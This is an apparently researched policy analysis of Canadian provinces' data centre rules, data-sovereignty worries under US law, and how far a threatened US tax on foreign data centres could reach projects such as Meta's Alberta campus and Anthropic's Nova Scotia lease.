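Ontario wanted data centres but would not subsidize them. In August, Premier Doug Ford's government proposed a "Data Centre Playbook" that offered faster permits and "white glove service". In return, any centre drawing more than one megawatt, a threshold low enough to cover nearly every serious project, would join a new class of electricity customer and pay higher rates than other industrial users. Ford said the province would offer no financial incentives and would "choose only the best projects", according to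 CTV News. He also told municipal leaders to bargain with the companies, which he said needed Ontario's energy, cool climate and workers.

In Ontario, Oakville and Mississauga each imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, while Hamilton's council rejected one, according to BTPM's *Canadian federal government presents its framework for data center development*.

Quebec once recruited data centres with cheap hydroelectric power, and attracted Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. But since 2023, a centre drawing more than 5 MW has needed a minister's permission to connect. Quebec also charges data centres about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly double what other large customers pay. A 100 MW centre running at full power all year would pay about $114 million, instead of roughly $60 million at the ordinary rate. Google and a coalition of data centre companies are among those challenging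 the higher rates in court and before the province's energy regulator.

British Columbia requires data centre developers to bid for a grid connection, which mines and forestry companies do not have to do. The province judges the bids on price and data sovereignty. The best-known recent plans there are from Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, which announced three large centres in and around Vancouver in the summer of 2026.

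Saskatchewan's framework, announced in late August, requires Canadian ownership. BetaKit concluded that this effectively excludes many of the US technology companies Alberta has courted. An American company might still be able to lease space in a Canadian-owned centre, as Anthropic plans to do in Nova Scotia. Saskatchewan said it was evaluating more than 30 projects, but as in Alberta, the number of proposals is a poor guide to how many developers will build.

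New Brunswick published a draft framework for data centres on 1 September and invited comments until 2 October. It would require new centres to cover any increase in utility costs and would rule out subsidies and cheap public land unless government policy authorised them. Calgary's Beacon Data Centres and VoltaGrid, a Texas company, had already proposed a controversial 390 MW centre at Lorneville, near Saint John. VoltaGrid's involvement could expose the project to a US tax. One member of the legislature called for a moratorium, but the government chose to write rules instead.

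Manitoba went furthest in the other direction. Earlier in 2026, Premier Wab Kinew's cabinet vetoed a very large data centre at Île-des-Chênes, near Winnipeg. Kinew said the project's "very limited economic benefits" did not outweigh "the serious environmental concerns", according to BTPM. The legislature also passed two laws to discourage similar proposals. Bill 20 lets the public utility, Manitoba Hydro, restrict data centres' power use at peak times, and Bill 39 allows levies on them of up to 100 per cent more than other industrial users pay. But Kinew did not ban data centres, and said Manitoba was still open to small ones.

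Newfoundland and Labrador had no separate policy for data centres and no hyperscale project. Its public utility considers data centres case by case, as it does other large industrial customers. Labrador has several smaller operations, including cryptocurrency mines, and its cold weather and hydroelectric power could attract larger ones.

### Ottawa's voluntary principles

The federal government published its Responsible Data Centre Development Principles on 3 September. The signatories promised that any centre they develop or use in Canada would serve a strategic purpose for the country and bring lasting local benefits. They also promised not to raise residents' power prices, to minimise water use, and to disclose more about their projects' local effects. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* that 23 companies signed at the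 start. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Canadian companies such as Bell, Telus and the AI developer Cohere.

The promises also apply to a tenant such as Anthropic, because of the words "or use". But they are voluntary, and Ottawa does not plan to enforce them. It presented them as a basis for provincial and municipal rules, so a promise about power bills is legally binding only where a province has put it into law or a contract.

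Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, defended the principles as part of a plan to build more computing capacity at home. "If we don't build the infrastructure of the future here," he said, Canada would have to buy it from somewhere else. This is an argument for having data centres in Canada, whoever owns them, so six of the largest American builders and buyers of computing power could sign the principles without giving up control of anything.

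Two days after the announcement, the energy journalist Markham Hislop complained mainly about who owns the data centres. In *Canada's Data Isn't Sovereign If Trump Can Demand It*, Hislop (2026) argued that the principles do nothing to protect Canadian data in US-owned centres from seizure under American law. He wrote that Ottawa might not have worried about this a few years earlier, when Canadians trusted the United States. But trade talks between the two countries had collapsed in August, and Carney had said that the Americans pressed Canada until the end to compromise on its sovereignty, the French language and its culture.

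### Data within reach of US law

Hislop's complaint is part of a broader argument that Canada should rely less on American technology companies. If that argument is right, losing some of their data centres might do the country little harm, or even help it. The people who made the argument most clearly in 2026 did so before the November threat. Most of them were criticising Canadian policy, and they were not discussing a US tax.

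Ford gave the best-known version of this argument on 17 August, at a convention of Ontario municipalities. He warned that without data centres in Ontario, Canadians' data could end up in Trump's hands, and added, "That guy would cut us off in like three seconds" (Fox, 2026, *Doug Ford says Ontario can’t let Donald Trump ‘control our data’*).

Ford was describing the dangers that the US government might obtain Canadians' data or stop Canadians from using computing services they depend on. His solution to both was to build in Ontario. That would be safer than relying on a centre in Virginia run by a company with no presence in Canada. It would help much less if an American company ran the Ontario centre, because the US government can give that company orders wherever its machines are.

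The main legal concern is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires technology companies under US jurisdiction to obey valid legal orders for data they control, even if the data is in another country. In *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, a post on a blog that campaigns against data centre projects, Shannon (2026) argued that keeping data in Canada is therefore necessary for sovereignty but not nearly sufficient. US investigators need a warrant or another legal order, and companies can contest one in court, but a Canadian government cannot guarantee that an American company will refuse to hand over data.

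Canadian ownership reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Shannon wrote that the law covers any company with US operations, which would include many large Canadian companies. Saskatchewan's ownership rule might also do little for data sovereignty if an American tenant controlled the data inside a Canadian-owned building.

This argument does not readily show that Canada would gain from losing an American project. If Meta abandoned its Alberta campus, it would still hold Canadians' Facebook and Instagram data, probably in the United States, where American authorities could reach it more easily. Canada would gain sovereignty only if a Canadian-controlled centre used the electricity that Meta gave up and Canadian hospitals, banks or governments then moved their data there.

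Ottawa's own spending shows how difficult it can be to rely less on US companies. According to Shannon, the federal government gave Cohere $240 million to pay for computing at a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, built by the US company CoreWeave. An internal federal document suggested that CoreWeave was chosen because its deal with the chipmaker Nvidia gave it early access to new hardware. Shannon took this as proof that the sovereignty policy was hollow, but it is also evidence that US suppliers are hard to avoid, because even a leading Canadian AI company with public money went to one to get the best chips.

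### What a province would save

The argument for accepting the loss of some projects is stronger when it is based on electricity, water and jobs. A large centre uses power that a province could supply to a factory, a mine or new homes, and it employs few people once running. In Manitoba, Kinew had already decided one such project was not worth having. His decision shows at least one premier was willing to act on this argument, although it applied to a single proposal with its own environmental problems.

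A critic might add that most of the benefits go abroad. The North Star's *Who benefits from Canadian AI projects?* (May 2026) argued that foreign AI companies would be the main users of centres built in Canada, and that many Canadian rules on safety, health, privacy and ethics would not apply to these companies. On this view, Canada supplies the land, power and water for a service it can't regulate or rely on.

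Losing a data centre lowers household electricity bills only if the province was charging the centre less than the full cost of its power. Ontario proposed charging the full cost. It also said it would favour closed-loop cooling, and losing a centre that uses it would save little water. Strict rules like these therefore weaken the case for turning American companies away, because they remove many of the drawbacks that make a project a bad deal.

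Provinces also differ in how easily they could replace an American customer. Quebec and British Columbia ration electricity among data centres, so another developer might soon take the power that an American company gave up. Alberta has gas to sell and Nova Scotia has wind farms to finance, so both would find an American customer harder to replace.

Polls in 2026 found Canadians almost equally split on data centres, according to BTPM, so a government that lost a project would anger some voters and relieve others.

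### Whether Canadian customers could replace American ones

The main argument against relying less on US companies is that the largest developers are American. Riehl made this point in his report on the threat, naming Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft as companies with multibillion-dollar projects in Canada. These developers also use much of the computing power themselves. A Canadian developer that took over an abandoned site would need money to build on it and a customer for the computing power, and might well have to look for that customer in the United States.

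The federal government is the most obvious Canadian customer, but it has set limits on what it will buy. In November 2025, The Logic reported that Ottawa planned to encourage enough data centres to meet the needs of its own departments and agencies. It could promise to buy computing power from a project or guarantee its financing. But Solomon said the government had worked out how much it needed, and that "we're not here to be backstopping everybody". The federal budget that year took the same approach. Hemmadi explained in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* that Ottawa would use its buying power but not yet commit large sums to construction, partly to protect the country if investment in AI turned out to be a bubble.

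Ottawa became somewhat more ambitious in January 2026, when it invited proposals for "sovereign" AI data centres larger than 100 MW. Companies with promising plans could sign a memorandum of understanding with the government and then discuss support. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), a note by a Canadian law firm, pointed out that the announcement gave few details of how a memorandum would lead to support. The scale is also modest compared with the American plans, since it would take almost ten 100 MW centres to match the first phase of Meta's campus.

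Private demand could make up some of the difference. BCG, a consulting firm, estimates that about 15 per cent of the world's demand for computing power will go unmet by 2030, and sees this as a chance for Canada to increase its share of the supply. If the estimate is right, a good site with power would not stay empty for long. But much of that demand comes from the same American companies, so the forecast is weak evidence that Canadian businesses could fill the space themselves.

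Canadian-owned centres would also need American equipment. After the trade talks collapsed, Ottawa announced counter-tariffs on $27.6 billion of US goods, including networking equipment, electrical cabling and cooling systems. In the 26 August opinion article *The trade war raises the stakes for Canada’s AI sovereignty*, McLellan (2026), who runs a communications firm, warned that the tariffs could raise the cost of building AI infrastructure in Canada. McLellan still expected the trade war to strengthen calls for sovereignty, and both effects seem plausible.

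Saskatchewan may provide the best evidence on whether Canadian companies can take over from American developers. If many of its 30 or more proposals find financing and tenants under the ownership rule, the loss of American developers elsewhere will look less serious. The province was still evaluating the proposals in early September.

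## Would the threat be carried out?

Houston's office gave the film tariff, which never took effect, as a reason to doubt the threat. But between May 2025 and November 2026, Trump moved from threatening that tariff to promoting a tax credit. This shift is more useful for judging the data centre threat than the tariff's failure to take effect.

### From film tariff to film credit

Trump first threatened a tariff on foreign films on 4 May 2025. He wrote on Truth Social that he had directed the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative to impose a 100 per cent tariff on all films produced abroad, according to UNB's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on foreign-made films*. He accused other countries of luring filmmakers away with incentives and called this a threat to national security. The instruction appears to be the closest he came to a formal step, and the White House said the next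 day that it had made no final decision.

Trump repeated his threat of a film tariff on 29 September 2025, again without giving a start date or a legal basis. Grantham-Philips and Wiseman (2025) reported in *Trump takes tariff war to the movies* that it was unclear how the tariff could work, because customs officers collect tariffs on goods at the border and a film can arrive as a digital file. Trump also did not explain what would happen to American films shot partly abroad. Ann Koppuzha, a lawyer who teaches at Santa Clara University, told them that making a film is more like a service, which a government can tax but cannot put a tariff on. Congress would have had to approve a tax.

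That November, Holtzblatt, McClelland and Wong of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, described the practical problems in *Tariffs On Movies Would Face Very High Hurdles*. They asked whether 40 seconds in a Paris jazz club at the end of *La La Land* would make it a foreign film. They also doubted that customs officers could value a film, since distributors usually license films instead of buying them and studios are known for creative accounting. A US law called the Berman amendment stops presidents from using emergency sanctions against information, including films, although lawyers disagreed on whether it covered tariffs.

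By the summer of 2026, the industry was offering Trump an alternative. Studios and unions spent months lobbying Congress for a federal tax incentive, and *Trump Calls on Congress to Pass Federal Production Tax Incentive* (Fuster, 2026) reports that he endorsed one on 31 August after meeting the actor Jon Voight. Members of both parties introduced matching bills in September. The bills would give producers a credit worth 20 per cent of qualifying costs, or up to 30 per cent in some cases, if at least three-quarters of filming days were in the United States.

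On 29 November, nine days after the data centre threat, Trump wrote that he was "working hard on legislation" to bring film production home. *Trump Cites Work on Film Production Legislation* (2026) pointed out that the bills were still in committee, and that their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress if they did not pass before the session ended. Almost 19 months after Trump first threatened a film tariff, there was neither a tariff nor a film credit.

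### How far the comparison holds

Both threats came suddenly and without a mechanism for carrying them out. Koppuzha's objection applies even more strongly to data centres, because a data centre in Alberta never crosses the border, while a foreign film at least reaches American viewers as an import the government could try to tax.

In other respects, though, a data centre is easier to tax than a film. It stands in one country, whereas a film can be shot in several. Its owner has to record the cost of the building and equipment in accounts that the US tax authorities can demand to see. Alberta already bases its own levy on the value of computing equipment. The Berman amendment would not obviously protect a building full of servers. Several of the difficulties that made the film tariff look absurd would therefore not stop a data centre tax, but Trump would still need to find a law to base it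 on.

The film plan also had a group of Americans who wanted the work back. The main union for backstage film workers said Trump had "correctly recognized" the threat from foreign competition, although it asked for a tax incentive instead of a tariff. Data centres have less support. Construction workers would welcome the jobs, but most voters did not want a centre near them, so a tax that sent more projects back to American towns would do little to help a politician win votes there.

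Trump was persistent about keeping AI at home. He had complained about Google's Finnish plans in September. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the November news conference he also said the United States would join a new AI programme with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", and compared losing data centres with the earlier loss of chipmaking. But he was persistent about films too, and while he kept that goal for a year and a half, he changed the method to one that the industry wanted.

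The same could happen with data centres. On 19 November, the day before the threat, the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for their energy use and grid upgrades. Trump said the bill would cause "tremendous amounts of new building", according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). It then went to the House of Representatives. Trump had blamed slow American permits for Google's choice of Finland, so the bill addresses his complaint more directly than a tax would.

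Alberta promotes itself partly on fast approvals and available power, and it would lose some of that advantage if American sites became easier to build on. Nova Scotia could also lose projects this way, even if it is right that the tax will not come. Canada's film industry faces a similar risk from the proposed credit.

### Threats that did affect Canada

Trump made several trade threats against Canada in 2025 and carried out most of the largest ones, so Houston's office could have picked other examples.

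| Threat | What followed |
|---|---|
| February 2025: 25 per cent tariff on most Canadian goods | Took effect on 4 March; days later Trump exempted goods that met the terms of the North American trade agreement |
| February 2025: 25 per cent tariff on steel and aluminium | Took effect on 12 March; Trump doubled it on 4 June |
| 27 June 2025: an end to trade talks, and a new tariff, over the digital services tax | Canada dropped the tax on 29 June, and talks resumed |
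| July 2025: 35 per cent tariff on goods outside the trade agreement | Took effect on 1 August |
| October 2025: an extra 10 per cent over an Ontario television advertisement against tariffs | Trump did not impose it |

The digital services tax is the clearest case of a threat that worked without Trump carrying it out in full. Canada passed the tax in 2024, retroactive to 2022, and large technology companies, most of them American, were due to make their first payments on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks and said he would announce a tariff on Canada within a week. Late on 29 June, before he had announced a rate, the federal government said it would repeal the tax and cancelled the payments.

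Trump carried out part of the threat by stopping the talks, which was easy because a president can do that without anyone's approval. Ottawa could meet his demand with a single decision, and the payment date gave it a reason to decide quickly. The concession restarted the talks, but the 35 per cent tariff took effect less than five weeks later.

The November threat has none of these features. It did not ask Canada for anything, so neither Ottawa nor a province could end it by making concessions, though the companies could. If Google or Microsoft quietly delayed a foreign project to stay on good terms with the White House, the threat would have worked even if no tax was ever imposed. It would be hard to prove that the threat caused the delay, because companies delay data centres for many reasons and seldom explain them.

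The tariffs Trump imposed on Canada had a stated rate, a start date, a law he could cite and a customs service ready to collect the money. The film tariff had only a rate, and the October 2025 threat had a rate but no start date. Neither took effect. The data centre tax had none of the four, which makes it much harder to carry out. This comparison supports Nova Scotia's doubt better than the film example alone.

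### A tax passed by Congress

Congress could tax data centres abroad, and legislation suits such a tax better than any other possible route. Congress already taxes US companies on much of what their foreign subsidiaries earn, and it clearly has the power to tax the buildings and machines those companies own abroad. The House would have to pass the tax first, then the Senate, and Trump would have to sign it.

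US tax law had already become less favourable to such buildings. Under rules dating from 2017, companies could exclude a 10 per cent return on their foreign buildings and equipment from the main US tax on foreign subsidiaries' income. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 ended this exclusion, starting in 2026. The change may cost little for a centre in Canada, because companies can usually subtract most of the Canadian income tax they pay from the US tax, and Canadian rates are higher. Congress would have to limit that credit or create a separate charge to make the tax "tremendous".

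Republicans had little time to pass the tax because they would control both chambers of Congress only until early January 2027. Congress was drafting a reconciliation package, according to The News International's *President Trump gives update on legislation to bring film, TV production* (2026). Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Film unions wanted their credit in the package. A data centre tax could in principle be added too, but Trump had not announced any such plan, and he would have had to find votes within weeks for a tax increase on some of the country's largest companies.

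After January, Trump would need Democratic votes to pass the tax. The Verge, a technology news site, expected this to make the promise harder to keep, according to Inquisitr. That is probably right. Democrats have no general objection to taxing technology companies or foreign profits, but anger about data centres helped elect many of their new members, who had promised to restrict the centres. They would have little reason to vote for a tax intended to bring more data centres to the United States.

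### Tariff laws and emergency powers

Trump has usually preferred measures that do not need a vote in Congress. For most of 2025, he based his broadest tariffs, including the 25 and 35 per cent tariffs on Canada, on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 law lets a president block or regulate many kinds of transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that a power to "regulate" imports does not include it.

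A tax on American companies' foreign buildings would be at least as hard to defend, because it would not concern imports, which the law does mention. Trump could still declare an emergency and impose the tax, and companies might have to pay while they sued, but he recently lost on a very similar question.

An outright ban, which Trump suggested on 20 November with the words "not going to allow", could have a better chance in court than the tax he threatened the same day. The emergency law allows presidents to prohibit transactions involving foreign property, and the US government has used it since January 2025 to stop American investors from putting money into certain Chinese AI and chip companies. Trump would have to argue that data centres in a friendly country create an "unusual and extraordinary threat", which sounds implausible for Alberta. But in 2025 he declared an emergency over drugs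 and migrants crossing the Canadian border.

The ruling did not stop Trump from using tariffs. He replaced the emergency tariffs with a 10 per cent global tariff under a law that limits such measures to 150 days. When that tariff expired in July, he imposed new ones on 60 countries under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, officially because of their laws on forced labour (Datoc, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*, 2026). NPR's *A defiant Trump imposes replacement tariffs on biggest US trading partners* (2026) noted that the administration had timed the new tariffs to begin as the old one ended. Many of the new rates were in double digits, according to AP's *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026).

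These replacement laws suit goods much better than buildings. Three of them matter here.

- Section 122 of the Trade Act, the basis for the 150-day tariff, lets the president act alone, but only on imports and only at rates up to 15 per cent.
- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the basis for the steel and aluminium tariffs, requires the Commerce Department to investigate whether imports threaten national security. The president then decides what to do about those imports.
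- Section 301 requires the Trade Representative to find that a foreign government's conduct is unfair to American commerce. It allows tariffs on that country's goods and also fees on its services.

Section 301 is the closest fit because it covers services, and a data centre in Canada can sell computing to customers in the United States. But the Trade Representative would need to identify something unfair that Canada had done. Alberta's welcome for Meta is unlikely to qualify. Saskatchewan's rule that Canadians must own the data centres is a more likely candidate, so the law might be more effective against a province that kept American companies out than against one that let them in. A fee on Canadian services would also not affect a centre that served only Canadian or European customers.

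Trump could also punish Canada for hosting the centres by putting tariffs on other Canadian goods. Those tariffs would hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI, and they would not tax the companies he was complaining about.

### Chips, contracts and permits

An AI data centre is of little use without advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. The Commerce Department controls their export and can change its rules without Congress's approval. Its November rules against Chinese access to American chips included limits on exports to several Southeast Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Companies have generally been able to ship advanced chips to Canada without a licence, so Commerce would have to write a new rule to hold up a Canadian project. Such a rule could stop a data centre as effectively as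 any tax, even if the building was finished and had power.

In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. Critics objected that the constitution forbids taxes on exports. The agreement still shows how Trump might get something like a tax without a vote, by making a company pay for permission it needs. Nvidia accepted because it could not make those sales without a licence. A company planning a data centre in Canada could face a similar choice if the Commerce Department started to require export licences for Canada.

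The administration would have reasons to hold back. Restricting chips for Canada would reduce Nvidia's sales. Refusing them to American companies in Edmonton would also be hard to reconcile with the programme Trump ordered in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI systems, including data centre hardware.

Contracts and permits are less exact tools. Federal agencies buy cloud computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a project on federal land needs federal approval. Officials could favour companies that built in the United States or slow approvals for those that built abroad. Laws govern how agencies award contracts and decide on permits, and a company could sue, but it might rather change one foreign project than fight the federal government, its largest regulator and one of its largest customers. This kind of pressure can affect a company wherever it builds, but it would affect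 a Canadian developer such as EverWind only through its American tenant.

### Khan's view, and the case against it

Jaxson Khan, a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School, expected the threat to "blow over" after lobbying by the large technology companies. He also runs an AI company, so he may have an interest in keeping people calm, but what happened with the film tariff supports his main point. Lobbyists gave Trump another way to bring film production back to the United States, and he stopped pushing the tariff. Technology companies have more money and better access to the White House than film studios, and many of them would want to lobby. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle all have data centres abroad, and Reuters also named Equinix and Digital Realty, two American companies that mainly run data centres for others.

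The film example also suggests that lobbying can take a long time. Nearly 16 months passed between the first film threat and Trump's endorsement of a credit. A developer that had to arrange loans in the winter of 2026–27 could not wait that long to find out whether Khan was right.

Riehl reported that Khan also pointed to Trump's loss of Congress. That loss makes a new tax law less likely, but it does not affect chip licences or private pressure. The midterm votes against data centres may make Trump more likely to act, because each refusal that sends a company to Canada gives him another reason to be angry.

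Other published judgments mostly agreed with Khan. Semblen reported that MercoPress, a South American news agency, thought the measure would probably face opposition from the companies and Congress. None of the experts in the main reports predicted that Trump would impose the tax. The best argument for taking the threat seriously is that many people also expected the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 to pass without serious effect. But those tariffs rested on laws that let the president act first and defend himself in court later. He has no such law for a tax on foreign data centres, so the tax looks unlikely, though some form of pressure on individual companies is quite plausible.

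### Washington after 20 November

According to Stan, the White House published a summary of the news conference that repeated Trump's remarks on data centres, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. The summary shows that his staff did not dismiss the threat as a slip, though it does not show that anyone had started work on a tax.

By 5 December 2026, there was no public sign of an executive order, a bill or an official explanation of how the tax would work. The affected companies do not appear to have commented on the tax. Officials from Google and Meta spoke to the Associated Press for its story on the threat, but they discussed their efforts to win the trust of American communities by being more open about their plans. Both companies had good reason to say no more, since a public objection could have provoked Trump and a promise to build at home could have damaged projects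 they still wanted abroad.

The two weeks of silence since the news conference are weak evidence that Trump had dropped the idea. He let almost five months pass between his two main announcements of the film tariff.

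## Which Canadian projects could a tax reach?

Meta's campus in Alberta is the Canadian project that most clearly fits the tax Trump described, because one American company is building it, will own it and will use it. Other projects divide those roles among several companies, some of them Canadian. Whether a tax would reach them depends on details Trump left open: whether the builder, the owner or the tenant pays, whether the tax covers existing centres or work already begun, and whether companies pay once or every year.

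### Builder, owner or tenant

Trump spoke of companies that build abroad. A tax on builders alone would reach Meta, but companies could avoid it on later projects by leasing centres that a Canadian developer builds and owns. Anyone drafting the tax would probably prevent this by including tenants or by counting a long lease as ownership, as US tax rules already do in some cases.

EverWind is to build and own the Point Tupper data centre and lease it to Anthropic. The main reports on the project do not identify EverWind's shareholders. Its founder and chief executive, Trent Vichie, earlier co-founded the New York investment firm Stonepeak, but that does not show that Americans own EverWind. If Americans do control the company, Congress could tax them on what it builds. Otherwise, a US tax could reach the project only through Anthropic.

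The 390 MW project at Lorneville, New Brunswick, has clearer American backing, though not all of it is visible. One of its two developers, VoltaGrid, is a Texas company that supplies gas-fired power. *Proposed AI data centre in Saint John faces scrutiny at open house* (Allan, 2025) reports that VoltaGrid's chief executive, Nathan Ough, told residents the project would be "one of the biggest capital investments we will make". VoltaGrid therefore seems to be investing its own money, not just selling generators. The project's environmental filing, which adamuptownsj and bingun (2026) discussed on a property forum, describes on-site generators that would run around the clock.

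Nadia Partners of New York formed the other developer, Beacon, according to *Data centre company planning to invest big in Alberta wants to consult*, an article by The IJF, a Canadian investigative news organisation. Reports usually describe Beacon as a Calgary company, but Beacon, which also calls itself Beacon AI Centers, describes Nadia as its "originating fund". Neither source names Beacon's current shareholders or says how Beacon and VoltaGrid would divide ownership at Lorneville. A tax on American builders would reach VoltaGrid's share, and might reach Beacon's too, depending on who controls Beacon and how the law defines an American company.

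The developers have not publicly named a tenant for Lorneville. In Alberta, Beacon has planned "shell" data centres, buildings that a hyperscaler can quickly fit out with its own equipment, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nadia Partners launches Beacon AI Centers*. If Lorneville follows that model, Beacon and VoltaGrid would pay for the building and the power supply, and the tenant would pay for the chips. An American tenant could then owe tax on its equipment even if the building were not taxed.

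The cost estimates suggest that tenants would do much of the spending. City councillor Greg Norton put the investment at Lorneville at "upwards of $2 billion", according to Connect CRE's *Beacon, VoltaGrid Propose Data Centre at Spruce Lake*. Baxtel's *Beacon*, a trade directory entry, gives "up to" $2 billion. A total of $2 billion would be about $5 million per megawatt, compared with $13 million, excluding chips, at Meta's campus. The estimate may be low, or it may leave out most of what a tenant would install.

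### Work already begun and centres already open

By November, Meta was building its centre, EverWind's Point Tupper project had a plan and a signed lease, and Lorneville had neither its approvals nor a named tenant. An exemption for centres under construction would therefore spare only Meta. An exemption for signed contracts would probably spare Point Tupper as well, but neither exemption would cover Lorneville.

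Exempting work already begun would fit Trump's aim of getting companies to build at home. A tax can change where a company puts its next centre, but Meta cannot move a half-built one to West Virginia. Trump may not exempt such work, however. He said he would stop the project in Finland, even though a Google subsidiary had already been preparing two of the sites.

A tax on existing data centres would make no difference to Meta or Anthropic, neither of which had one in Canada before these projects. It would matter much more to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and IBM, which have all invested in Quebec. Microsoft also has data centres around Toronto, and Amazon has them in Calgary. Such a tax would therefore affect Ontario and Quebec, whose governments had said nothing publicly about the threat, as much as the two provinces that responded to it.

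Microsoft's expansion is one of the multibillion-dollar projects that Riehl mentioned. In December 2025, the company said it would invest $19 billion in Canada between 2023 and 2027, including more than $7.5 billion in the two years after the announcement. It had presumably spent much of the $19 billion by the time Trump spoke, so a tax on new construction would apply only to the remainder, while a tax on ownership could apply to everything it had built.

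The choice between a single tax and a yearly one matters because Trump's term ends in January 2029. In July 2026, Meta expected its centre to come online in two to three years, according to The Canadian Press' *Meta data centre in Alberta to start up* (2026), which means the second half of 2028 at the earliest. A yearly tax on operating centres would cost Meta at most about half a year's payment before Trump left office, whereas a single tax on construction would fall mostly within his term. This assumes that the tax would end with his presidency, but a tax passed by Congress would last until Congress repealed it.

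### The projects compared

The American role in two other Alberta developments is uncertain. Beacon has announced an initial 4.5 GW of data centres near Chestermere, High River, Acheson, Langdon and Beaumont and in Sturgeon County, and forecasts investment of up to $10 billion. That is only about $2 million per megawatt, so the forecast probably covers only the building shells, a first stage or both. In Sturgeon County, Beacon would also own and operate an 800 MW gas-fired power plant to supply AI centres on the same site, according to Beacon AI Centers' *Participant Involvement Program Summary Report*. The federal government decided in March 2026 that this project needed no further federal assessment. In the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Request for Reconsideration and Further Review*, a nearby landowner objected because of the possible strain on electricity, water and farmland.

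Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, wants to build an even larger project, Wonder Valley, a nine-gigawatt AI campus south of Grande Prairie (MacPherson, 2026, *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews*). The project has no confirmed American owner or tenant, but few companies outside the United States could use that much computing power.

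The first four columns of the table show what companies, governments and the press have reported. The last column is an interpretation, since there was no tax to apply. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Project | Size and cost | Stage | US role | Possible exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta campus, Alberta | About 1 GW in the first phase; $13 billion without chips | Under construction | Meta builds, owns and uses it | High, unless the tax exempts work already begun |
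| Point Tupper, Nova Scotia | 95 MW, perhaps rising to 420 MW; about $8 billion, plus $2 billion for wind farms | Planned; lease signed | Anthropic is the tenant; EverWind's shareholders not identified | High if tenants pay; otherwise depends on who owns EverWind |
| Lorneville, New Brunswick | 390 MW; about $2 billion | Under provincial review | VoltaGrid is a co-developer; a New York fund formed Beacon; no tenant named | High for VoltaGrid if builders pay; uncertain for Beacon |
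| Beacon sites, Alberta | 4.5 GW; up to $10 billion | Planned | A New York fund formed Beacon; no tenant named | Depends on Beacon's owners and future tenants |
| Microsoft expansion, several provinces | $19 billion from 2023 to 2027 | Some centres open, others planned or under way | Microsoft invests and uses the centres | Partial for a tax on new work; much greater if existing centres count |
| CoreWeave centre, Ontario | — | Built | CoreWeave built it; the Canadian company Cohere is a customer | None from a tax on new work; high if existing centres count |
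| Wonder Valley, Alberta | 9 GW; cost — | Planned; facing court challenges | None confirmed | Unknown until it has owners and tenants |

The CoreWeave centre in Cambridge has an American builder and a Canadian customer, Cohere, the reverse of the arrangement at Point Tupper. A tax on the owner could raise the computing costs that Ottawa is helping Cohere to pay, so Canadian taxpayers could pay part of an American tax.

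Greenlight, the power plant beside Meta's campus, is not in the table because it is not a data centre. A US tax would apply to it only if the law also covered power plants built to serve data centres. The Morgan Stanley fund that owns part of Greenlight could then owe tax.

### A hypothetical 20 per cent tax

As an illustration, suppose the United States imposed a single 20 per cent tax on the construction cost of data centres abroad, with no exemption for work already begun.

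The tax on the $13 billion Meta plans to spend in Alberta would be $2.6 billion. Meta would owe it whether the law taxed the builder, the owner or the user. If the law exempted money already spent, and Meta had spent $3 billion, the tax would fall to $2 billion. If the law also covered chips, which are not included in the $13 billion, each $10 billion spent on them would add $2 billion in tax.

A yearly tax of 2 per cent on the same $13 billion would raise $260 million a year, slightly more than the $250 million a year that Alberta expects the project to bring Albertans. It would take ten years to cost Meta as much as the one-time tax.

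The data centre part of Point Tupper would cost about $8 billion, so the single tax on it would be $1.6 billion. It is much less clear who would pay the tax.

- **EverWind** might pay if the tax fell on builders or owners and Americans controlled the company. Unless its 20-year lease with Anthropic lets it raise the rent to cover a new tax, it could not easily pass the cost on.
- **Anthropic** might pay if the tax fell on tenants, or if EverWind owed the tax and could add it to the rent. Spread evenly over 20 years, $1.6 billion is $80 million a year before interest, or about two cents for each kilowatt-hour the full campus would use.
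- **Nobody** would pay if the tax fell only on American builders and owners, and EverWind turned out to be neither. The same would be true if the law exempted leases signed before it took effect.

Anthropic could bear the cost more easily. It spent US$7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center* (2026), and $1.6 billion is roughly a sixth of that. EverWind has not announced any other data centre tenant whose rent could help it pay.

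The $1.6 billion figure also depends on EverWind building the whole campus. Anthropic is the tenant for the 95 MW first phase, which would account for about $1.8 billion of the cost if spending is proportional to power. The tax on that phase would be only about $360 million.

### What a threat can do without becoming law

A company may change its plans because of a possible tax even if it does not expect one. If delaying its choice of site from December to March would cost little, it may as well wait to see what Washington does. Waiting would cost Meta, which already has land, approvals and workers on site, much more than a company that has only asked Alberta about permits. The threat should therefore affect the least certain projects most, and many of those might never have gone ahead anyway.

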